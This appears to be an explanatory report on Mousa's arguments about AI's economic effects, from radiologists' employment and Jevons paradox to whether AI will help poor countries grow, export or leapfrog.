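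Mitchell Katz, the head of New York's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, also emphasized regulation but reached a different conclusion, saying in 2026 that hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, a rebuttal on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes hospital leaders' case that AI would save money and does better at breast screening, but that regulations stand in the way. It argues that AI is not ready to replace radiologists at any meaningful scale.

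David Lubarsky, a hospital executive who appeared on the same panel as Katz, later said that people had misrepresented his position. He had meant that AI correctly reads 99.97 percent of essentially negative scans in low-risk patients, according to *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a blog post by Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists. That figure measures how rarely AI raises a false alarm on a healthy patient. A hospital would also need to know how often AI misses disease, the error that leads to lawsuits, before letting it read scans alone.

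Mousa gives three causes for radiologists' continued employment, but if Katz is right about the technology, regulation and insurance now account for most of it. Radiologists' jobs would then be less secure than the essay implies, because a legislature can change a rule much faster than a profession can change its work.

### Reading time and the demand for scans

Mousa's third premise is about what would happen if AI could read scans and were allowed to. Researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that the radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and sometimes to patients, teaching, and reviewing orders.

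This share can be used to calculate how many more scans it would take to keep every radiologist employed. If all the work behind an average scan is 1 unit, reading is 0.36 and everything else is 0.64. If AI halves the reading, a scan takes 0.18 + 0.64 = 0.82 units. The same staff can then handle 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22 times as many scans, so demand has to rise by 22 percent to keep them all busy. If AI does all the reading, a scan takes 0.64 units and demand has to rise by 56 percent. In either case, if demand rises by more than that, hospitals need more radiologists than before. This is an example of Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper raises demand so much that total use of the resources behind it grows.

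The calculation assumes that the other work grows in step with the number of scans. Calls to other doctors probably do, but teaching may not. If none of the other work grew, demand would have to double to keep the whole staff busy after reading time halved, and no number of extra scans would be enough if AI did all the reading.

The result also depends heavily on the 36 percent figure. A reader at *Works in Progress* noted that the study's working day included meals and personal time, and that much of the rest was teaching and procedures that many radiologists never do. Conversations with colleagues took up only 17.8 percent. A reader of the reprint added that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. The table shows how much the number of scans would have to rise to keep staffing unchanged. The 60 and 80 percent shares are made-up examples for radiologists who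 mostly read.

| Share of time spent reading | AI halves reading time | AI does all the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 22% more scans | 56% more scans |
| 60% | 43% more scans | 150% more scans |
| 80% | 67% more scans | 400% more scans |

Demand has risen this much before, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans. In emergency departments, the typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient who had gone home fell from 76 hours to 38. Whole-body CT scans, once reserved for exceptional cases, became routine for injured patients. Imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Mousa wrote that no radiologists lost their jobs because of the switch to digital images.

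A rise of 60 percent would be just enough for the radiologists in the 2012 study if AI did all their reading, and far too little for someone who reads all day. The 60 percent figure may also overstate the effect of faster reading. The former UCLA professor's one objection was that CT and MRI use had been growing long before hospitals went digital. Reading is also only part of the cost of a scan. Even if AI made it nearly free, someone would still have to pay for the machine, and patients would still have to wait for one.

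The record pay and vacancies of 2025 do not test this premise. By one estimate Mousa cites, only 48 percent of radiologists used AI, and in a survey of those who had started using it, 19 percent reported a high degree of success. AI had barely begun to make reading cheaper, so it can't be the main reason for the demand. A shortage of radiologists explains the pay more simply. Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2025) reported a projection that the supply of radiologists would grow by nearly 26 percent over 30 years if the number of trainees stayed the same, and that the shortage would last into 2055 unless someone acted. In June 2026, another of the publication's weekly roundups still called the shortage "concentrated and stubborn."

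The reader who raised the point about remote work thought Jevons paradox was sound in general but that regulation and payment rules explained this case better. That seems right for the years up to 2025. Jevons paradox is better understood as Mousa's forecast of what happens once AI reads many scans, and the evidence for it is the switch from film.

### Other jobs

Radiology has become a standard example in arguments about AI and work, and CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* presents it as the leading case of AI helping workers without replacing them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had reached a similar conclusion before Mousa's essay through different reasoning. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Narayanan said he knew of no task at which radiologists still beat AI, yet their numbers were growing. He suspected that economists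 go wrong when they treat a job as a bundle of separate tasks. He said people rarely see their own job that way but find the idea plausible for jobs they don't know well.

Mousa disagrees with him about how good the models are, but she gives much the same warning about judging jobs from the outside. She told Yeoh that she worries when someone concludes from a benchmark score that AI can replace, say, 87 percent of the people in a profession. She would first ask which parts of the job are less visible, which are hardest, and which rare events a worker must get right even if they come up only 1 percent of the time. In 2026 she was still looking for better measures, and the profile describes her at a dinner on the economics of AI, debating what payments data, usage data and benchmarks can show.

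She expects software to create more human work at first in jobs where tasks are varied, mistakes have serious consequences and demand grows as the price falls. Some jobs aren't like that, such as content moderation, where machines already make 94 percent of decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram. A reader of the essay gave bank tellers as another example, arguing that once machines took over their routine work, banks had no other profitable work to give them.

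Mousa presents radiology as a guide only to the first years after models do well on a profession's benchmarks, and she wrote that sharp increases in AI capabilities could change the pattern. She told Dimagi that demand for scans must be fully met at some point, and that extra demand would not protect radiologists if AI made them radically more productive or replaced them completely. Her argument is also about rich countries, since patients in many poorer ones may be unable to see a radiologist at all.

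She therefore takes the possibility of large job losses seriously. When Yeoh asked about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, Mousa called it slightly overrated for today's labor market but potentially underrated as a response to future disruption from AI. She said the idea had dropped out of American politics after a presidential campaign some years earlier, and she expected it to return. She saw few concrete proposals for what governments should do if AI displaced many workers, and wanted more people to work on them.

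## What Mousa says AI will do for poor countries

Mousa's essay on radiologists was about countries that already have them. Where doctors are scarce, she told Yeoh, AI should be compared with the care available now. The examples she gave Dimagi were a long trip to a city hospital, a community health worker with too many patients, and no care at all. A model that would be a bad substitute for a specialist in New York could still be much better than these.

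Jackson, who interviewed her for Dimagi, pointed out that some useful jobs in global health, such as coaching community health workers, don't exist because nobody can pay for them. He asked whether a chatbot half as good as a coach would be worth releasing, and Mousa thought people discuss such cases too little. The answer depends on what "half as good" means, because a chatbot that gives half as much good advice is better than no coach, but one that is wrong half the time may be worse.

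In these interviews from late 2025, Mousa's main hope was that AI would multiply what scarce staff could do. It could help doctors see more patients, officials spend budgets more efficiently, and pharmacies know what to stock and when. She suggested to Yeoh that a tool might make a doctor a few seconds faster with each patient. Saving ten seconds of a five-minute appointment would let a doctor see only about 3 percent more patients. Larger gains would require automating whole steps, such as reading scans.

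### Languages with little training data

Language models learn mostly from English text and do worse in languages with less text to learn from. According to *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), the models work well for the 1.52 billion people who speak English, less well for the 97 million who speak Vietnamese, and worse still for the 1.5 million who speak Nahuatl.

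A small misunderstanding can be dangerous in medicine. Mousa told Dimagi that a model has to distinguish whether a pregnant woman is describing swelling, bloating or inflammation. She expected more recordings and text in these languages, including health vocabulary, to make the tools much more accurate at a fairly low cost.

She called the underlying problem path dependency. Companies design a technology for their first customers, who usually live in the same country, so it fits badly when it later reaches poorer countries. She thought a philanthropist could do a lot with a little money because the companies have little commercial reason to change this. She also suggested benchmarks for the tasks that governments of poorer countries care about. She warned that projects running in parallel to the leading AI companies soon go out of date. That favors funding data over custom models, because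 developers can train each new model on the same data.

Mousa's March 2026 article in *The Economist* covered work by Tuka Alhanai at New York University Abu Dhabi and Mohammad Ghassemi at Michigan State University, who developed a way to compare language models. HIFA highlighted the article's point that the people who could benefit most from the tools find them hardest to use. Chair (2026) wrote in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, for the Masakhane African Languages Hub, that this was a long-standing concern and that accuracy in some African languages is low enough to raise questions about safety.

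### Early failures and wider risks

Mousa also worried that if funders announce they want AI projects, charities that already do good work may add AI they don't need so they can apply. She called this "AI washing". She advised Dimagi's listeners to start from what AI is unusually good at and then look for problems it could help solve. For example, a chatbot can tailor advice to far more people than a text-message campaign can.

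Mousa also worried about whether patients would trust AI. In some countries, she told Yeoh, most people know AI only as a tool scammers use to send WhatsApp messages and make calls. If a clinic then adopts a weak diagnostic model that makes serious mistakes, patients may refuse a far better one three years later. But waiting also harms patients, most of all in the places that made Mousa hopeful, where they have no doctor in the meantime. She didn't say how good a model should be before a clinic uses it, but she wanted evidence from patients' health as well as benchmark scores. She also didn't want AI to distract funders from programs with much stronger evidence.

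Mousa also told Dimagi that highly capable AI could pose broader safety risks, and that excitement about its uses in development might make people too quick to welcome work with consequences that are hard to foresee. Yeoh asked whether people overrate existential risk from AI, the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. Mousa answered, "I wish it were more evenly rated." She said that in the San Francisco Bay Area it can feel as if almost nothing else is happening, while people in many other parts of the country barely discuss it. She didn't say in that answer how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

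### From the podcast to Malawi

In early 2026 Mousa questioned economists and policymakers about these issues in a podcast series with Oliver Hanney of VoxDev, an outlet for development economics research. The series began on 3 February with Ideas in Development's *Economists vs Technologists on AI*. The hosts' recap, VoxDev's *The development economics of AI* (2026), describes a tool that transcribes hearings for Indian courts, which have a backlog of 50 million cases. Judges who tried it got stuck trying to update their web browsers. Umar Saif, a former technology minister of Pakistan, described large parts of the world as data deserts, with no patient records, land registries or systematic figures on crop yields for AI to use.

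In *We don't know why Malawi is poor* (May 2026), Mousa responded to a claim that AI would make farms in poor countries far more productive and so start rapid growth. Malawi is a democracy that has had no war and has no oil or mineral wealth to distort its economy. Farm technology has already improved a great deal, yet subsistence farming still dominates. Mousa concluded that technology is not the binding constraint there, meaning the obstacle that limits growth so much that removing others changes little.

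Readers proposed other explanations for Malawi's poverty. One pointed out that the country ranks 147th of 165 for economic freedom. Another reader complained that AI appears only in the last paragraph. The title also weakens the conclusion, because if nobody knows why Malawi is poor, nobody can be sure that much better technology wouldn't help.

### Why AI may not repeat the success of mobile phones

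On 10 June, *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle* (Mousa, 2026) extended the argument to poor countries in general. Leapfrogging means skipping a stage of development, such as landlines. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, under 2 percent of adults had landlines, but mobile networks reached about half of the region's adults within two decades. In Kenya, the mobile payment service M-Pesa lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty. Mousa gave five reasons to expect less from AI.

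AI needs complements, which are things it must have to be useful. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. About 60 percent of the region's people live within reach of mobile broadband but don't use it, and a basic internet device costs the poorest fifth about 99 percent of a month's income. AI also needs data from the places where people will use it. In a South African screening study, a tuberculosis model validated elsewhere flagged only about 25 percent of the abnormal X-rays. In Uganda, a skin diagnosis app with a reported accuracy of about 70 percent put the right diagnosis among its top five guesses only 17 percent of the time. Firms need good managers as well. When researchers gave Indian textile firms free consulting, productivity rose by 17 percent, but slowly, and most firms never adopted the same practices on their own.

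AI might be useful enough to attract investment in the things it needs that poor countries lack. Mousa replied that several of these are usually missing at once, so investors gain little by supplying only one. She added that electricity has been useful for 140 years and still hasn't reached those 600 million people. That example is weaker than it seems, because mobile phones spread through the same region even though they also need charging. Saif thought capable models might run on phones within five years, which would reduce the need for internet access but make the missing data more important.

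Mousa's next reason is that AI helps most with office work, and poor countries have little of it. In low-income countries, about 57 percent of workers are in farming and a third in services. In high-income countries, 3 percent are in farming and 74 percent in services. If all workers produced the same amount to begin with and AI made every service worker 10 percent more productive, output would rise by 7.4 percent in the rich countries and 3.3 percent in the poor ones. The figure for poor countries is rough. Service workers there usually produce more than farmers, which would raise it, but many are traders and drivers whom AI helps little, which would lower it. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* also reports that AI is less likely to affect jobs in low-income countries.

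Fewer affected jobs could be good news, because AI would put fewer people out of work. Mousa answered that growth comes from the same disruption, so a country that avoids it also misses the growth. Others expect AI to work without people soon, in which case a country wouldn't need office workers to benefit from it. She replied that such AI wouldn't need local workers, and the profits would go to whoever owned it. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog is more hopeful. It argues that where experts are scarce, full automation could help less educated workers, who could ask AI for an entire marketing strategy. A shopkeeper would keep the extra sales even if a foreign company owned the model. The post adds that such systems will probably still need oversight by experts, and that only better-off countries such as Brazil and India may have enough of them.

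Mousa also applies the argument about Malawi to health. If a clinic finds 40 breast cancers a year but can treat only 20, a model that finds 40 more will save few lives until the clinic can treat more people. Five-year survival for breast cancer is around 90 percent in the United States and 40 percent in South Africa, and Mousa doubts that earlier detection by AI would do much to close the gap. AI-assisted ultrasound lets a midwife spot a dangerous pregnancy, but the mother still needs to be able to reach a hospital with a surgeon, blood and power. In farming, advice often taught people new methods but didn't reliably raise their profits, because they lacked credit or buyers. In *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development*, Rethink Priorities also tries to work out how AI would interact with the constraints on poor countries, including geography, institutions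 and trade.

Mousa accepts that AI sometimes addresses the right obstacle. Tuberculosis is a likely case, since antibiotics can usually cure it once it is diagnosed, and the MIT Kuo Sharper Center reports that South Africa and Zambia already use software to look for it on chest X-rays. Credit may be another. Apollo Agriculture uses satellite images, phone data and repayment histories to score farmers for loans, and its system reaches more than 350,000 of them in Kenya and Zambia. That shows AI can ease one of the shortages on Mousa's list, though it doesn't show that the farmers earn more. One reader of her essay asked whether nurses with AI could leapfrog general practitioners. Mousa gives examples but doesn't count cases, so how often AI will remove the main obstacle is still a matter of judgment.

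Even useful technologies tend to help the better off first. During the Green Revolution, when high-yield crops spread through poor countries, inequality rose between farms and between regions. Singapore uses Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict, and Nigeria 0.2 times as much, so the average person in Singapore uses it about 23 times as much as the average person in Nigeria. To those who expect the gap to close as AI spreads, Mousa replied that people with more resources will still gain more from it, and that an early lead can bring lasting advantages.

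Her last reason is that other countries will pay to use AI that American and Chinese companies own. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for advanced AI and own all fifty of the top-ranked models. Josh Lerner, an economist who appeared on the podcast, made a similar point that every country could have excellent AI tools while a few places keep most of the profits for decades.

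How much the rest of the world pays for AI depends partly on free alternatives. In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, Hanney suggests that some governments may do best to wait a few years for small models that anyone can download, instead of borrowing to build data centers. According to Hanney's *10 things on AI and development*, the economists Rohit Lamba and Raghuram Rajan want India to develop its own models. Hanney thinks most countries would be foolish to try to join the leaders in AI.

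### Health gains and national income

The June essay is mostly about prosperity, a different outcome from the one Mousa discussed in 2025, so it is less of a reversal than it seems. She considers the objection that AI matters more where experts are scarce, because each doctor it helps serves many more people. She agrees that this matters for human welfare but says it is not the same as prosperity. Her team counts a cured patient as a gain even if national income doesn't change. *AI and the future of development*, a more hopeful essay, raises the possibility that living standards in poor countries could rise a lot without any growth in GDP.

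Her view of health changed somewhat. She had told Yeoh that a shortage of skilled people often held poor countries back. In June she wrote that the binding constraints in most of them are political and structural, not a lack of information, and she applied the same reasoning to cancer and childbirth. Both can be true in different places, but AI can help less where the later view is right.

Economists disagree about how AI will affect incomes in poor countries. Shipena's *AI trade gains could lift low-and middle-income economies* reports World Trade Organization scenarios for 2040. If poorer countries catch up on policy, AI raises GDP by 11 percent in low-income countries and 12.2 percent in high-income ones. With faster adoption, low-income countries gain 15.3 percent. The first scenario fits Mousa's claim that poor countries will gain less than rich ones, though 11 percent is not a small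 gain. Both scenarios depend on investment in digital infrastructure, which she doubts will come.

Other economists' views are closer to Mousa's. Dan Björkegren, whom Hanney quotes, expects AI that assists knowledge workers to favor rich countries. Asha Sundaram and Dennis Wesselbaum warn of "AI-poverty traps" in countries without the infrastructure and skills to use the technology, according to the University of Auckland's *Economists urge action to prevent ‘AI poverty traps’* (2025). Sundaram also works on a project in Ethiopia that uses AI and mobile-money data to help small businesses get credit, so the warning is about what happens without better policy. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* warns that AI could increase inequality between countries after a period when poorer ones were catching up.

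Hanney argues that trials of single tools can't settle what AI will do for poor countries, and wants development economists to work on scenarios and models of whole economies. A trial can show whether a tool helps the teachers or nurses who use it, but not how AI will affect their country's exports.

### What poor countries can still sell

Mousa's next essay, *AI could keep poor countries poor* (Mousa, 2026), is about exports. She wrote that every country with sustained rapid growth since 1950 had relied on them. Exports bring in foreign currency, and foreign customers teach producers to improve. When researchers randomly assigned foreign orders to small Egyptian rug workshops, profits rose by 16 to 26 percent and the weavers eventually made better rugs. Mousa feared that AI would end this route to growth, a danger that the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial intelligence could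 mean technological advancement but only for a privileged few* and AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) had raised earlier.

Factories already provide fewer new jobs. Bangladesh's garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024 while employment in the industry stayed flat. Office work for foreign clients employs 5.8 million people in India's technology industry and 1.9 million in Philippine call centers and back offices. Both totals are still growing, but hiring has slowed. India's largest IT firms took on about 600,000 graduates in the 2022 financial year and 120,000 in 2025. Mousa acknowledged that part of this drop came from the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The evidence of AI's effect is cleaner on freelance platforms, where clients were advertising 20 to 33 percent fewer writing and translation jobs within a year of ChatGPT's launch.

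Low wages might still protect these workers. Rajan told the podcast that India keeps its cost advantage if workers in both countries have AI. Mousa has answered this kind of argument by pointing out that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls 10 to 50 times a year. At those rates, an AI agent that cost 100 times as much as a worker in Manila would match the worker's wage in about 14 months to two years. Rajan's argument holds until AI no longer needs a worker beside it, at which point Mousa's applies. Even before then, the price of automation limits what people can charge. Posted rates for translation on the freelance site Upwork fell by more than 20 percent after ChatGPT appeared.

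In *What can poor countries sell in the AI age*, Mousa (2026) then looked for replacements. A good one would earn foreign currency, employ many people and make them more productive over time.

| Option | Scale | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling data for AI | Tens of thousands of workers in Nairobi and Manila | Firms move to cheaper workers, and demand is shifting to experts |
| Food | Kenya's flower industry earns over $800 million a year | Farms need fewer workers as they improve, and processing employs few |
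| Tourism | $42.6 billion for Africa in 2024 | Not every country has attractions, and productivity grows slowly |
| Data centers | 100 to 200 jobs at a very large site | Smaller sites mostly serve local customers |
| Clean energy | A $10 billion hydrogen project in Namibia | Its main prospective customer withdrew |
| Migration | $654 billion sent home to poor countries in 2024 | Rich countries can close their borders |

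Mousa considers migration the most promising of these for many countries, but calls it a "depressing" answer because the growth happens somewhere else. It is also politically fragile. Britain opened a visa route for foreign care workers in 2022 and recruited over 220,000, then closed the route to new overseas applicants in 2025, when the sector still had more than 100,000 vacancies. The Philippines has sent workers abroad under a national program since 1974 but has not had an industrial takeoff. One reader replied that the country built a strong service export industry over the same period. Mousa's figures for its call centers support this. Another reader, commenting on the Malawi essay, expected automation of office work to raise demand for manual labor, which would give poor countries more to export.

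A grantmaker may value migration more highly than a growth economist does. Mousa cites research finding that the same worker earns about four times as much in the United States as in the median country of origin. By her team's formula, quadrupling one person's income for a year is worth 50,000 × ln 4, or about 69,000 of its internal dollars. So a grantmaker could spend up to $69 for each extra year someone works abroad and still meet a bar of 1,000 internal dollars per dollar spent. Coefficient Giving says her portfolio includes migration.

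Mousa's AI grants are harder to trace. Neither Coefficient Giving's profile of her nor her Roots of Progress Institute page lists any, so outsiders can't yet compare what she funds with what she writes. She told Yeoh in late 2025 that the organization had no program for AI in development yet, but by May 2026 the subject was one of her portfolio's main interests. Her interviews suggest she might look to fund language data and benchmarks. She also told Yeoh that people building AI for health, farming and weather forecasting may share many problems, and that she was considering how a funder could help.
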